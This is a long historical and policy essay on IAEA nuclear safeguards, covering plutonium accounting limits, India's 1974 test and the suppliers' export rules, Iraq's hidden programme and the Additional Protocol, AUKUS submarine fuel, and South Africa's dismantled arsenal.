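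An inspector needs a threshold above which to raise the alarm. The advisory group wanted no more than a 5% chance of a false alarm, which puts the threshold at 1.645 standard errors, or about 118 kg. It also wanted a real diversion to set off the alarm up to 95% of the time. To be detected 95% of the time, the true loss has to be another 1.645 standard errors above the threshold, for a total of 3.29 standard errors, or about 237 kg. That is roughly 30 significant quantities. Lyman reports Miller's result for Rokkasho as 246 kg, which implies a slightly larger throughput.

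On the same assumptions, if a thief took exactly 8 kg over the year, the alarm would go off about 6% of the time, compared with 5% if nothing was missing.

Better measurement reduces the amount of material unaccounted for, but the remainder can still be large at a big plant. Fischer reports that when ten IAEA inspectors tested their methods at an American reprocessing plant in 1967, less than 0.3% of the material was unaccounted for. At a plant handling 7,200 kg of plutonium, 0.3% would be about 22 kg, or nearly three significant quantities.

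The agency knew about the problem. According to Lyman, it adopted a looser target for each plant, based on what accounting there could realistically detect. The agency had dropped that target from its criteria by 1991. Lyman, a critic of the agency at the Union of Concerned Scientists, suspects that dropping it helped hide how poor the accounting was.

### More frequent balances, and what happened at Tokai

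One answer is to draw up the balance more often. If the plant in the example did so every month, it would handle 600 kg between balances. The same 1% error would be 6 kg, and inspectors could reliably detect a loss of about 20 kg. To detect 8 kg, they would need a balance roughly every 12 days. Even these figures are optimistic, because they leave out errors in measuring the stock inside the plant and hold only if the thief takes everything at once. A thief who took a little each month would be harder to catch, especially if the instruments were always wrong in the same direction, because those errors add up over the year.

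A full inventory also interrupts production, so plants usually take one only once a year. Between inventories, operators can estimate how much material is in the process while it is running, a method known as near-real-time accountancy. A system described this way may not track material closely, as the Thorp plant in Britain showed. In 2001 its operator, BNFL, and Euratom described the method as fully operational there. Four years later BNFL discovered that a broken pipe had leaked dissolved fuel containing an estimated 190 kg of plutonium over about nine months. BNFL then said that its accounting system was not designed to follow material so closely. Lyman acknowledges, however, that the plant's safeguards staff noticed the discrepancy before any safety alarm revealed the leak.

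The agency's other answer is containment and surveillance. Anyone diverting plutonium has to remove it from the building as well as hide the loss in the accounts, and cameras and seals can make removal much riskier. This is a fair reply to Miller, whose figure measures only the accounts. But cameras can't measure how much plutonium is in a pipe, and once the accounts show a gap, somebody still has to find the material.

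That happened at a plutonium fuel plant at Tokai in Japan. Powder stuck to the equipment after the plant opened in 1988, and by 1994 about 69 kg of plutonium was unaccounted for. Instruments indicated that it was still inside, but with an uncertainty of about 15%, so the agency could not rule out that at least 8 kg had gone. It wanted the operator, PNC, to cut open the sealed boxes where staff handled the plutonium and measure what was there. PNC refused until the Nuclear Control Institute, an American campaign group, made the discrepancy public in 1994. PNC then spent $100 million on cleaning and replacing equipment, and by November 1996 it had reduced the unexplained amount to less than 10 kg.

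So most of the plutonium had been in the plant, and the case is not evidence that Japan diverted any. But the agency's goal was to detect a loss within a month, and it took years to establish that no large loss had occurred. The 1971 rules allowed the Board to increase the pressure by making a "not able to verify" finding, as it did against Iran in 2025, but it never made one against Japan.

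## India, the exporting states and the countries outside the treaty

The inspection rules of 1971 applied only to countries that had joined the NPT. India had not joined, and on 18 May 1974 it exploded a nuclear device under the Rajasthan desert. Two IAEA inspectors were in the country that day. One of them, Dimitri Perricos, had arrived the evening before and learned of the test from newspaper front pages at his hotel, according to Reyes's (2024) review of Elisabeth Roehrlich's *Inspectors for Peace*. The plutonium came from a reactor that the inspectors had no right to inspect, so they had not overlooked anything.

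### Why no agreement stopped the test

Canada had supplied that reactor, a large research reactor called CIRUS, which had been running since 1960. The United States provided its heavy water. India had promised Canada that it would use the reactor and its products "for peaceful purposes only", a clause that Abraham and Ramana quote, and had made a similar promise to the United States in 1956. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, describes the safeguards in the Canadian agreement as minimal.

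Neither promise settled whether a nuclear explosion could be peaceful. India said it could, and that the test was meant to explore the use of explosives in mining and earth moving. Others had taken the idea seriously too, since the United States had run its own programme of peaceful explosions and the NPT has an article on sharing their benefits. But the treaty also bars states without nuclear weapons from making any nuclear explosive, because a device for digging a canal would also work as a bomb, and India had not accepted that rule.

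Both suppliers had seen the danger before the test. Schneider (1974) recalls in *Indian Nuclear Explosion*, a US diplomatic cable sent on the day of the test, that Washington had warned India in 1970 that it would not consider any explosive made with CIRUS plutonium peaceful. India disagreed. Canada's nuclear regulator had concluded in 1972 that India could easily divert enough material for a first device and pass the loss off as scrap. Schneider also found "no dissimulation" in Indian officials' public statements, since they had spoken openly of studying peaceful explosions. Joseph Cirincione, an American arms control expert, was harsher, writing in a 2006 report covered by Dawn that India had cheated on its commitment and now admitted that it had tested a weapon design. He is probably right about the test's purpose, but the suppliers had left India room to argue by never defining "peaceful"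 in the agreements.

Pakistan raised the test at the Board's meeting in June 1974. Every governor who spoke, except India's, expressed concern, but Fischer records no suggestion that the Board should condemn the test. CIRUS was not under IAEA safeguards, so the Board could not find India in breach of a safeguards agreement.

### The exporters combine

The exporting countries had more leverage than the Board did. The NPT already forbade its members to sell nuclear material or specialised equipment to states without nuclear weapons unless safeguards applied, but it did not list the equipment. The Zangger Committee, a group of exporters led by the Swiss official Claude Zangger, had been meeting since 1971 to agree on a list, which it published in September 1974. Selling anything on the list triggered safeguards on the plant or material involved, but the rest of the buyer's programme could stay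 closed to inspectors. France, a major exporter, had not joined the treaty and took no part in the committee.

France and West Germany were then reported to be close to selling reprocessing and enrichment technology to countries outside the NPT. In late 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a wider body, the Nuclear Suppliers Group. About fifteen governments first met in London in 1975, and France attended on condition that the meetings were private. The group agreed on its first guidelines in September 1977, and the IAEA circulated them early in 1978. Exporters were to require safeguards on the plants they sold and on any plants that a buyer built with transferred technology. They were also to insist on physical protection of nuclear material, control re-exports, and show "restraint" in selling reprocessing and enrichment technology. According to Fischer, that restraint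 became a complete halt to authorised sales.

The United States went further in its Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978, which generally allowed a country without nuclear weapons to buy from American suppliers only if it accepted comprehensive safeguards. Leventhal (2005), in *CIRUS Reactor’s Role in a U.S.-India Nuclear Agreement*, argues that the act would not have existed without CIRUS and the revelation that the United States had supplied the reactor's heavy water. The oil crisis also contributed, because American officials expected it to spread nuclear power, and plutonium with it, around the world.

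For years only a few exporters, including Canada, Australia and the Scandinavian countries, joined the United States in requiring buyers to accept comprehensive safeguards. The whole Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted this requirement in 1992, after inspectors found that Iraq had bought much of its secret enrichment equipment from companies in member countries. By 1995, Fischer reports, every importer except India, Israel and Pakistan had accepted comprehensive safeguards, and China was the only major exporter that did not require them.

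Exporters have to act together to impose inspections. If only Canada demands them, the buyer can go to France, but if every exporter does, the buyer must accept them or build the equipment itself. Exporters also keep their leverage after the first sale, because a reactor needs fuel and spare parts for decades. India was short of heavy water after its nuclear test and turned to the Soviet Union, which promised 200 tonnes in 1976 and 1977. The first 50 tonnes came without safeguards, according to Nuclear Weapon Archive, a website run by enthusiasts, but India had to accept monitoring to get the rest. American export controls on advanced AI chips rely on the same kind of dependence.

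### The charge of a cartel

Many developing countries called the group a cartel. They pointed out that the NPT promises its members "the fullest possible exchange" of peaceful nuclear technology, yet the 1977 guidelines treated a country that had joined the treaty no better than one that had stayed out. A state could therefore give up nuclear weapons, open all its plants to inspection and still find nobody willing to sell it an enrichment plant. The exporters had also written the rules in secret, without the countries the rules would affect.

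The American act caused particular resentment because it changed agreements already in force. The United States wanted to decide case by case whether a customer could reprocess fuel of American origin. Switzerland, which was having trouble getting that consent, joined the developing countries in criticising the policy at the 1980 NPT review conference. Meanwhile, the nuclear-weapon states continued to separate plutonium for their own warheads.

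In 1977 President Carter launched an international study of nuclear fuel cycles, hoping it would show on technical grounds that disposing of spent fuel was safer than reprocessing it to extract the plutonium. Sixty-six countries took part in at least some of its 133 meetings. The participants would not call any fuel cycle more dangerous than another, and concluded that a decision to build the bomb is essentially political. Fischer thinks this sensible, but adds that reprocessing produces material that can be used in a weapon and disposing of spent fuel does not.

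The word "cartel" partly fits the group. Its members protected their own businesses by restricting the sale of a technology that they continued to use and sell as a service, though they did not fix prices. But there was also a good security reason to limit reprocessing, because it is where inspectors have the most trouble accounting for plutonium. The exporters could have answered part of the complaint by giving NPT members better terms from the start. They eventually did so in 1992, when they adopted the condition that only countries with comprehensive safeguards could buy.

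### Khan's workshops

Export rules agreed by governments did less to stop private traders. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the 1970s for a Dutch subcontractor of the enrichment plant at Almelo. He went home with the plant's designs and a list of companies that might supply crucial components. Pakistan used them to build its own enrichment plant, buying many of the parts from European firms. The exporting states' control lists covered finished centrifuges better than they covered the tubes, magnets and machine tools needed to build one.

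Khan later began to sell the kinds of goods he had learned to buy. His customers included Iran, Libya and North Korea. Middlemen in Dubai arranged orders, and workshops in several countries made the parts. In October 2003 Western governments had a ship, the *BBC China*, diverted to Italy, where officials removed centrifuge parts bound for Libya. The company in Malaysia that had made them said it had not known what they were for. Khan confessed on television in February 2004, and Pakistan's president pardoned him.

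Neither Malaysia nor the United Arab Emirates belonged to the suppliers' group. Once Khan had the designs, he needed only competent machinists and a country that did not check exports closely, so a customer could avoid the established exporters. In April 2004 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which requires every state to control such exports and to outlaw trafficking by private parties. This closed the legal gap, though many governments still had to write the laws and train customs officers to enforce them.

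Pakistan had broken no safeguards agreement by making bomb material, because it had never agreed to open the plant to inspectors. It tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, days after India tested again. Israel has never acknowledged having nuclear weapons, though it is widely believed to have them. The agency has little power over these countries. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, the Security Council called on Israel to put all its nuclear activities under safeguards, and the agency's General Conference suspended technical assistance to it. Israel, which already had its own reactor and plutonium, did not comply.

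### The exemption of 2008

India had little uranium of its own, but the suppliers demanded comprehensive safeguards, which would have required it to give up its weapons. In 2005 the United States offered to persuade the suppliers' group to make an exception if India separated its civil plants from its military ones and let the IAEA inspect the civil plants.

In 2006 India published a plan to put 14 of its 22 power reactors, built or under construction, under safeguards by 2014. It chose which ones, kept the other eight and its fast breeder programme outside, and promised to shut CIRUS in 2010. The Board approved the safeguards agreement in August 2008. The suppliers' group granted the exemption in September, after India repeated that it would voluntarily refrain from testing. The group decides by consensus, so any member could have blocked the exemption. Several smaller members had held out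 for stricter terms but gave way under heavy American pressure.

Supporters argued that India was never going to disarm, that thirty years of denying it nuclear trade had not stopped its weapons programme, and that inspecting more of its plants was better than inspecting few. They added that India had a good record of not passing on its technology, needed electricity, and would now follow the group's export rules. Mohamed ElBaradei, then the IAEA's Director General, backed the agreement on similar grounds.

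Critics replied that the exemption gave India most of the trade benefits of the NPT without its main obligation. Other governments had given up weapons partly to get those benefits and might question whether doing so had been worthwhile. Imported fuel would also let India save its own scarce uranium for bombs. And if the Nuclear Suppliers Group made an exception for a friend of the United States, China could ask for one for Pakistan.

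The deal covered 14 reactors, but six were already under inspection through earlier agreements, so it added eight. More importantly, inspecting a civil reactor does not limit what a military reactor produces. The effect on India's arsenal is unclear. NTI's *India Nuclear Overview* describes the arsenal as sizable and growing but attributes this mainly to the conflict with Pakistan, which would have continued without the exemption. There was also a clear commercial interest. A chronology from NTI (2011) cites a report that the United States and France were pressing Japan in June 2010 to make its own nuclear deal with India, so that companies including General Electric and Areva could use Japanese components there.

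The suppliers' strongest leverage had been that they all set the same conditions for buyers. When they made an exception for India in 2008, they showed that a country with a large enough market and a powerful enough sponsor could negotiate different terms.

### Fuel for submarines

A newer dispute concerns countries inside the treaty. Under AUKUS, a pact announced in 2021, the United States and Britain are helping Australia replace its six diesel submarines with eight nuclear-powered ones. *Charting the Course* (Darwish, 2024), a reply to critics of the plan, confirms that the transfer includes weapons-grade uranium. Australia would rely on Article 14 of its safeguards agreement, the 1971 provision for submarine fuel. Rauf (2025), a former IAEA official, writes in *Naval Nuclear Propulsion* that West Germany and Italy were instrumental in getting that provision. Rauf warns that using it would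 prevent the agency from keeping continuous track of the fuel.

The Chinese foreign ministry's *Working Paper on Nuclear Submarine Cooperation* (2023) argues against the plan. It says that inspectors who aren't allowed to learn military secrets can't verify fuel inside a submarine reactor, and that other countries will follow Australia's example. It also calls for all IAEA members to decide by consensus what Article 14 means before Australia uses it. Russia has taken a similar position. *AUKUS Poses Nuclear Proliferation Threat* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, says that in September 2026 Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, accused the agency's leadership of acting under American and British pressure.

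The three AUKUS partners answered China at the Board that month. In the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners IAEA September 2026* (2026), they say that the drafters of the NPT foresaw naval propulsion and that the Statute lets the agency negotiate with each country in confidence. They have also said that the fuel will arrive in sealed reactor units and that Australia will neither enrich uranium nor reprocess fuel. The fuel would be difficult to steal while the reactor remains sealed, but inspectors could not measure it as they measure material in a civil plant.

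Precedent supports each side on a different point. An open committee of member states wrote the model agreement, and China wants to use that process again. But the agency has always negotiated individual agreements with the country concerned and then taken them to the Board. Australia's arrangement is an individual one, but because it is the first of its kind, it will also influence how everyone interprets Article 14. The drawback of China's proposal is that a consensus rule would give China a veto over submarines that might one day operate against its own navy.

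The talks were still going on in June 2026. *Agenda item 11* (Australian Mission to the UN in Vienna, 2026), a statement on behalf of the three partners, reports discussions on where to draw the accounting boundary around the fuel. It also says that inspectors were already visiting relevant sites and taking environmental samples. The partners promise to send the finished arrangement to the Board "for appropriate action", which leaves open whether the Board could reject it.

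By November no country had concluded an Article 14 arrangement, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *IAEA ‘satisfied with the level of engagement’ in first report*. Brazil was negotiating one for a submarine project older than AUKUS, and South Korea had held its first technical consultation in October. South Korea plans to make its own fuel from imported uranium enriched to no more than 20%, which it would have to enrich much further for a bomb. That makes the fuel less dangerous than Australia's, although South Korea would handle it in its own plants rather than receive it sealed. VOA's *US backs IAEA authority to negotiate South Korean submarine safeguards* reports that China objected again at the Board on 18 November, and that the United States replied that the agency already had the authority to negotiate. China's warning that others would follow Australia now looks stronger than it did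 in 2023. Its objections have not stopped either set of talks, and Washington, which approved South Korea's plan in 2025, still has influence over it through the supply of uranium. A South Korean official told Korea JoongAng Daily that the United States would not provide the material if the consultations with the IAEA went badly.

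## Iraq and the extension of inspection to undeclared sites

Iraq, unlike India, had joined the NPT and accepted safeguards on all its nuclear material. It nevertheless ran a secret weapons programme for about ten years, and the agency learned how large it was only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War. Governments then took six years to agree on how far inspectors could look beyond the sites a country declares.

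### The attack on Osirak

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a research reactor that France had built for Iraq at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. It was under IAEA safeguards and had not yet started up. The Israeli government claimed in its *Statement on the Bombing of the Iraqi Nuclear Facility* (1981) that the reactor was meant to make atomic bombs for use against Israel.

According to Fischer, Israeli officials suspected that the Iraqis would surround the core with natural uranium between inspections, run the reactor at full power to turn some of that uranium into plutonium, and remove the material before the inspectors came back. The agency was inspecting only twice a year, which seemed to leave plenty of time.

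Hans Gruemm, the head of the agency's safeguards department, replied in *Safeguards and Tamuz* (1981) that the agency had never meant to keep to that schedule. France had delivered only about 12 kg of highly enriched uranium, less than half of what the agency assumes a bomb needs. Inspectors would have come every two weeks after more fuel arrived, and cameras would have monitored the reactor after it started up. To make one or two bombs' worth of plutonium a year, Iraq would also have had to install conspicuous equipment and use several full loads of French fuel.

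Roger Richter, a former inspector, disputed this. In testimony included in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The Israeli Air Strike* (1981), he doubted that inspectors could have detected secret plutonium production. Gruemm replied that his critic had never been to Iraq. According to the IAEA's record of the 1981 General Conference, Cuba complained that an American inspector had passed confidential agency documents to the US mission in Vienna and had spoken to the Senate committee the day after he resigned.

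Fischer thinks the inspectors would have caught any attempt to make much plutonium at Osirak. He also thinks that, in hindsight, Iraq obviously planned to build a bomb. Both can be true because Iraq had other routes to a bomb. Gruemm had dismissed Iraq's uninspected facilities as useless without plutonium from Osirak, but a country can also make bomb material by enriching uranium, which needs no reactor. Gruemm also mentioned that Iraq had a store of uranium concentrate that would come under safeguards only when somebody purified it.

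The attack damaged confidence in the agency even though its inspectors had found nothing wrong. Sigvard Eklund, the Director General, told the Board that Israel had in effect attacked the safeguards system. He later informed the Security Council that the Board had condemned the raid and reaffirmed its confidence in safeguards by 29 votes to 2, with 3 abstentions. The Israeli physicist Yuval Ne'eman had said that safeguards were good as long as a country respected them, but that it could leave the NPT at three months' notice. Gruemm agreed that detection would deter nobody unless governments expected the Security Council to act on it.

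The agency nearly lost its largest contributor, the United States, over the dispute. At the 1982 General Conference the Arab states lacked the two-thirds majority needed to suspend Israel, so they tried to reject its delegation's credentials, which took only a simple majority. The vote was tied until Madagascar's delegate said that the count had left him out. The motion passed by one vote, and the American delegation walked out. The rejection lapsed when the conference closed within the hour, but the United States stayed away from the agency's work until February 1983.

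### The programme beside the inspected buildings

Iraq's secret programme apparently began in 1981. Historians disagree about whether the Israeli attack delayed an Iraqi bomb or drove the work into hiding and sped it up. In 1992, Davis and Kay estimated that the programme had cost $5–10 billion and employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers. Kay had led some of the inspections that exposed the programme.

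Iraq tried several ways of enriching uranium and invested most heavily in electromagnetic separation, which the United States had used during the Second World War and then abandoned as inefficient. A calutron turns uranium into a beam of electrically charged atoms and bends the beam with a magnet. Atoms of uranium-235, the kind a bomb needs, are lighter than those of uranium-238 and follow a slightly tighter curve. If the heavier atoms travel half a circle with a radius of one metre, the two kinds land about 13 mm apart, in separate collectors. The process uses enormous amounts of electricity, but Western analysts were looking for centrifuges, and few expected anyone to revive it.

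Much of the research took place at Tuwaitha itself. The Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb* describes numerous buildings there that housed the early work on calutrons and on gaseous diffusion, another enrichment method. The site had more than 80 buildings besides those under safeguards. The reactors that inspectors visited stood at one end, near the entrance, and a high earth bank hid much of the rest. Fischer thinks that only a low flight over the site would have revealed how much was going on. The agency can now view sites from above in commercial satellite images, and Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports that it acquired more than 2,800 of them in 2025.

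Iraq put the larger plants at Tarmiya and Ash Sharqat, two sites it had never declared. Thorne, who later took part in the inspections, recalls that before 1991 the agency's information on Iraq came only from its twice-yearly visits to Tuwaitha.

### What the rules forbade and what the agency did not ask

The 1971 rules allowed routine visits only to declared plants, so inspectors could not enter the other buildings at Tuwaitha or undeclared sites elsewhere. An AI agency that could enter only the data centres a government had declared would have the same weakness.

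The agency had the power to request a special inspection, but it had never done so at an undeclared site, and it had almost no grounds for a request. It had no access to satellite intelligence, which governments were unwilling to share for fear of revealing what their satellites could see. Western governments and the Soviet Union also tended to favour Iraq during its war with Iran, which gave them a political reason not to look too closely. Fischer doubts that more curious inspectors would have learned much more at Tuwaitha.

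The agency had more choice about how often to visit. It set the number of inspections by the amount of material in each reactor rather than the total in the country. Iraq had more than 25 kg of highly enriched uranium, the amount the agency considered enough for a bomb, but it was split between two reactors at the same research centre. Each held less than 25 kg, so inspectors came twice a year. Counting the material together would have meant at least four visits a year.

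After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, its government planned a crash programme to seize the reactor fuel just after an inspection, enrich part of it further and build a single bomb before the inspectors returned. Fischer considers the plan implausible, and the inspectors later found the fuel untouched. More frequent inspections would have halved the time available for the crash programme, though they would not have exposed the calutrons.

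The agency did press some states harder. In September 1981 Eklund told the Board that it could no longer verify the fuel at a reactor in Pakistan and another in India. Pakistan had begun making its own fuel, and objected that its agreement did not include the extra checks the agency wanted. Both countries accepted additional measures after Eklund's report. Those cases involved a specific gap in the records at known reactors, whereas the agency knew of no such gap in Iraq.

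### Inspection after a defeat

In April 1991, after a coalition led by the United States had driven Iraq out of Kuwait, the Security Council adopted Resolution 687, which made the ceasefire conditional on Iraq giving up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes and accepting inspection. Inspectors could go anywhere without notice, copy or remove documents, take samples, and photograph whatever they wanted. Hans Blix, who had succeeded Eklund, set up an Action Team outside the safeguards department. A separate UN commission handled the other weapons and helped choose which nuclear sites to inspect.

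According to an IAEA report reproduced by FAS, Iraq first hid evidence by removing calutron equipment from Tuwaitha and Tarmiya before inspectors could see it. In June guards refused to let the inspectors into a site, but they saw workers loading calutron parts onto lorries and later recovered the parts. In September Kay's team found a large collection of nuclear documents in a building in central Baghdad. The head of the UN commission, Rolf Ekéus, told Britain's Iraq Inquiry that American data had led inspectors to the building. The Iraqis seized some of the papers and, when the team refused to surrender the rest, held the inspectors in a car park for four days.

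The documents and later inspections made it hard for Iraq to deny that it had sought nuclear weapons. The IAEA's *Rapport sur la septième inspection effectuée en Iraq* (1991) records that Iraqi officials acknowledged a programme to produce them in October. Dimitri Perricos was the chief inspector on that visit.

On 18 July 1991, before Iraq's confession, the Board made its first non-compliance finding against any country. Iraq was a member of the Board and cast the only vote against. In August the Security Council found that Iraq had also broken the NPT.

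Ekéus estimated in 1991 that Iraq could have had enough material for a bomb within 12 to 18 months. Weapon designers from four nuclear-armed countries studied the captured papers in 1992 and reportedly thought a first crude weapon was at least three years away. The two estimates partly measure different things, because a country with enough uranium still has to build a device that works. Ekéus's figure also depended on the unfinished calutron plants running almost without trouble from the first day.

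By September 1994 the team had made 634 visits to 151 sites and supervised the destruction of more than 1,900 pieces of equipment and 600 tonnes of special alloys. A photograph in the IAEA Bulletin shows Iraqi workers at Tuwaitha pouring concrete into the sealed boxes used for handling radioactive material, to make them unusable. But the inspectors had not yet heard of the crash programme. They learned of it in August 1995, after General Hussein Kamel defected to Jordan and Iraq handed over a hidden archive, so the agency depended partly on a defector even with the strongest inspection powers it has ever had.

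### Programme 93+2

No government would accept those powers voluntarily, so Blix looked for a version that would work in peacetime. He told the Board in July 1991 that inspectors could find hidden programmes if they had information about where to look, a clear right to go there at short notice, and the Security Council's support if a government refused.

Hans Blix, the agency's director general, quickly got part of what he had asked for. The agency's Board confirmed that special inspections could cover undeclared sites, though it expected them to be rare, and agreed that the agency could use intelligence from governments. It also asked states to report a new nuclear plant when they decided to build it. The old rule had normally required notice only about six months before nuclear material arrived. In January 1992 the Security Council's president declared on its members' behalf that they would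 take "appropriate measures" over violations that the agency reported, but the Council never made that commitment binding.

The next step was Programme 93+2, named because the agency's staff began it in 1993 and planned to present proposals within two years. North Korea had refused a special inspection that year, which showed how quickly such a demand could lead to a confrontation, so the staff wanted wider access to be routine. They also wanted to save money, because governments had frozen the agency's budget in real terms. If inspectors could be more confident that a country had no hidden plants, they could spend less time at its ordinary power reactors.

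The staff divided the proposals into those that existing agreements already allowed and those that required a new agreement. In June 1995 the Board approved the first group, which let inspectors take environmental samples wherever they already had access, make more visits without notice, and ask governments for more information about past work. Entering buildings that held no declared nuclear material required a new agreement.

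A committee open to all members drafted the model Additional Protocol over 55 meetings, and the Board approved it on 15 May 1997. Several European Union governments had revived the objections of 1970 that inspections could expose commercial secrets and that nuclear-weapon states were exempt. Some also doubted that inspectors could constitutionally enter private buildings that held no nuclear material, and they predicted that only responsible countries would sign.

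The protocol extends the older agreements in these ways:

| Place | Comprehensive agreement alone | With an Additional Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Other buildings on a nuclear site | No routine access | The state describes every building. Inspectors can enter on 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they are already inspecting the site. |
| Factories making enrichment equipment | No declaration | The state declares the work. Inspectors can request access to resolve a question. |
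| Uranium mines | No declaration | The state declares mines and their capacity. Inspectors can visit. |
| Any other location | Special inspection only | Inspectors can ask to take environmental samples on 24 hours' notice. |

Under the Additional Protocol, Iraq would have had to describe more than 80 buildings at Tuwaitha, and inspectors could have entered any of them at short notice. A false description would have been easier to check than no description at all. The protocol would have helped less at Tarmiya, because someone would first have had to suspect the site.

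The Additional Protocol limits where and when inspectors can go. They may not check declarations "mechanistically or systematically", so they need a reason to choose a location. Under an arrangement called managed access, a government can cover equipment or restrict a route to protect commercial secrets. If it cannot let inspectors take samples at a particular place, it must try to satisfy them another way, such as by letting them sample nearby.

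### What a cotton cloth can show

Environmental sampling lets inspectors test a government's account of a building without finding the equipment that may once have been there. They wipe walls, floors or machinery with a small square of clean cotton and seal it in bags for the laboratory. Enrichment plants that use uranium gas leak tiny amounts of it, which react with moisture in the air and settle as particles. Removing all of these particles from a building is extremely difficult.

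A particle of uranium oxide a thousandth of a millimetre across weighs about six trillionths of a gram but contains about 13 billion uranium atoms. About 90 million of them would be uranium-235 if the uranium were natural, and more than 11 billion if it were enriched to 90%. The laboratory measures the proportion of uranium-235 with a mass spectrometer, which separates atoms by weight on the same principle as a calutron.

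Testing the particles one at a time can reveal enriched uranium that an average would hide. Suppose a cloth picks up 1,000 particles of natural uranium and one particle of equal size enriched to 90%. Dissolving them together would give an average of about 0.81% uranium-235, which looks unremarkable compared with 0.72% in nature. Measuring the enriched particle by itself would show that it is bomb-grade material.

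But a particle doesn't prove that enrichment took place in that room, because second-hand equipment or a worker's clothes could have carried it in. Inspectors can tell little from it about the quantity of material, and they still have to choose what to wipe. The Action Team tried a broader approach in Iraq from 1992, testing rivers, lakes and canals, and by the end of 1996 it had found no trace of a hidden nuclear plant.

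### Who has accepted the protocol

The protocol is voluntary, and the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor counted 47 states that had a comprehensive agreement but no protocol in force at the end of 2024. Guinea and Somalia added protocols to their new safeguards agreements in 2026, according to the EEAS.

Many of the 47 have little nuclear activity. The more important hold-outs at that time included Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and Syria. Brazil argues that countries that have already renounced nuclear weapons should not take on more duties while nuclear-armed countries fail to disarm, and it guards its centrifuge designs. Egypt objects to stricter inspections for itself while Israel stays outside the NPT. The IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* (2024) shows that Algeria signed in 2018 but had not brought its protocol into force by the end of 2024. Iran signed in 2003 and applied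 the protocol for a time without ratifying it, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

The exporting countries could have pressed states to accept the protocol by making it a general condition of supply, as they did with comprehensive safeguards in 1992, but they never have. When they tightened their rules on enrichment and reprocessing technology in 2011, they accepted a regional inspection system as a temporary substitute for the protocol, which suited Argentina and Brazil. The European governments had predicted that only responsible states would sign. More states signed than they expected, but they were closer to right about the countries where extra access would matter most.

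Having a protocol in force isn't enough for the agency to reach its broader conclusion about a country either. The EEAS reports that the agency still had to evaluate 63 states with both agreements before reaching that conclusion.

### Judging the whole state

The old inspection criteria treated each plant separately, so inspections were most intensive in West Germany, Japan and Canada, which had the most nuclear material. During the 2000s the agency developed the state-level concept. Analysts identify the technically plausible ways a country could obtain material for a bomb, estimate how long each would take, and concentrate inspections on the steps that matter most. A country with a reprocessing plant needs different checks from one with only a research reactor and a factory that could make centrifuge parts. The analysts also consider how well the government cooperates.

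Russia began to object strongly in 2012. It complained that the staff had changed the basis of inspection without a clear mandate from the Board, and that judging a country as a whole would allow countries to be singled out for inspection because of political prejudice. It worried most about intelligence from other governments, which an accused country might never see and could not rebut. Several developing countries shared some of these doubts.

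The agency answered in two reports, in 2013 and 2014. It listed the factors it would use, said they were objective, and promised to check outside information before relying on it. The Board took note of the second report, and the agency continued to use the approach.

Russia has a point about accountability, since a government can challenge a published inspection quota more easily than an analyst's judgement. But the uniform method had its own bias towards inspecting countries with large, open nuclear industries, and it missed Iraq's undeclared work. Any system for finding such work has to let somebody decide what looks suspicious. The better safeguard against abuse is probably to let the accused government respond to the evidence and to let the agency reject evidence that fails its checks.

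### Right in 2003, and overruled

The quality of intelligence became critical when inspectors went back to Iraq. They had left in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and resumed full inspections in November 2002 under Security Council Resolution 1441. The US government said that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. It cited reports that Iraq had tried to buy uranium from Niger, and aluminium tubes that it believed were for centrifuges.

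Director General Mohamed ElBaradei reported to the Security Council on 7 March 2003, after 218 inspections at 141 sites. His inspectors had found no evidence or plausible sign of a revived nuclear programme. They thought the aluminium tubes were probably for rockets, as Iraq claimed. His staff had also compared the papers describing a uranium deal with Niger to genuine letters from Niger's government, and found that the papers were forged.

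The forgeries support Russia's later warning about intelligence from governments, though in this case the agency's own checks exposed them. Its inspectors were also in a much better position than in 1990, because they had years of captured records, knew the main Iraqi scientists and sites, and could go anywhere they wanted.

None of this gave ElBaradei any power over the governments that doubted him. In January he had told the Council that he needed a few more months to give credible assurance that Iraq had no nuclear weapons programme. On 16 March the US Vice President, Dick Cheney, said on television that ElBaradei was wrong and that the agency had a record of missing what Saddam Hussein was doing. The agency had missed much of it in the 1980s, but Cheney ignored what inspectors had learned since 1991. The invasion began on 20 March. In 2004 the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team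 that searched the country afterwards, reported that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and that it had found no sign of a concerted effort to restart it.

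## South Africa and the verification of a dismantled arsenal

South Africa, like Iraq, ended its nuclear weapons programme around 1991, but by then it had built six bombs. It dismantled them in secret, joined the NPT, and admitted what it had done only in March 1993. To be sure that it had kept nothing back, inspectors had to work out how much bomb material it had made over more than a decade at a plant that had already closed.

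### Six bombs and the core of a seventh

South Africa's work on nuclear explosives began, like India's, with a stated peaceful purpose. In 1971 the minister of mining approved secret research meant to help the mining industry. According to the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993), the prime minister redirected the work in 1974 towards a small nuclear deterrent. Stumpf (1995), who headed the state's Atomic Energy Corporation and chaired the committee that oversaw the dismantling, dates the change to about 1977.

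The date of the decision affects whether American sanctions could have prompted it. In 1976 the United States stopped supplying fuel for SAFARI-1, a South African research reactor under IAEA safeguards. It later applied its 1978 export act to contracts it had already signed. Stumpf argues that this pressure pushed the country towards the bomb and lost Washington the little influence it had. But F. W. de Klerk, the president who ended the programme, also dated the decision to 1974, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*. If he and the IAEA are right, the fuel cut-off came too late to have caused it. The cut-off did give South Africa a civilian reason to run its enrichment plant, which went on to make the reactor's fuel.

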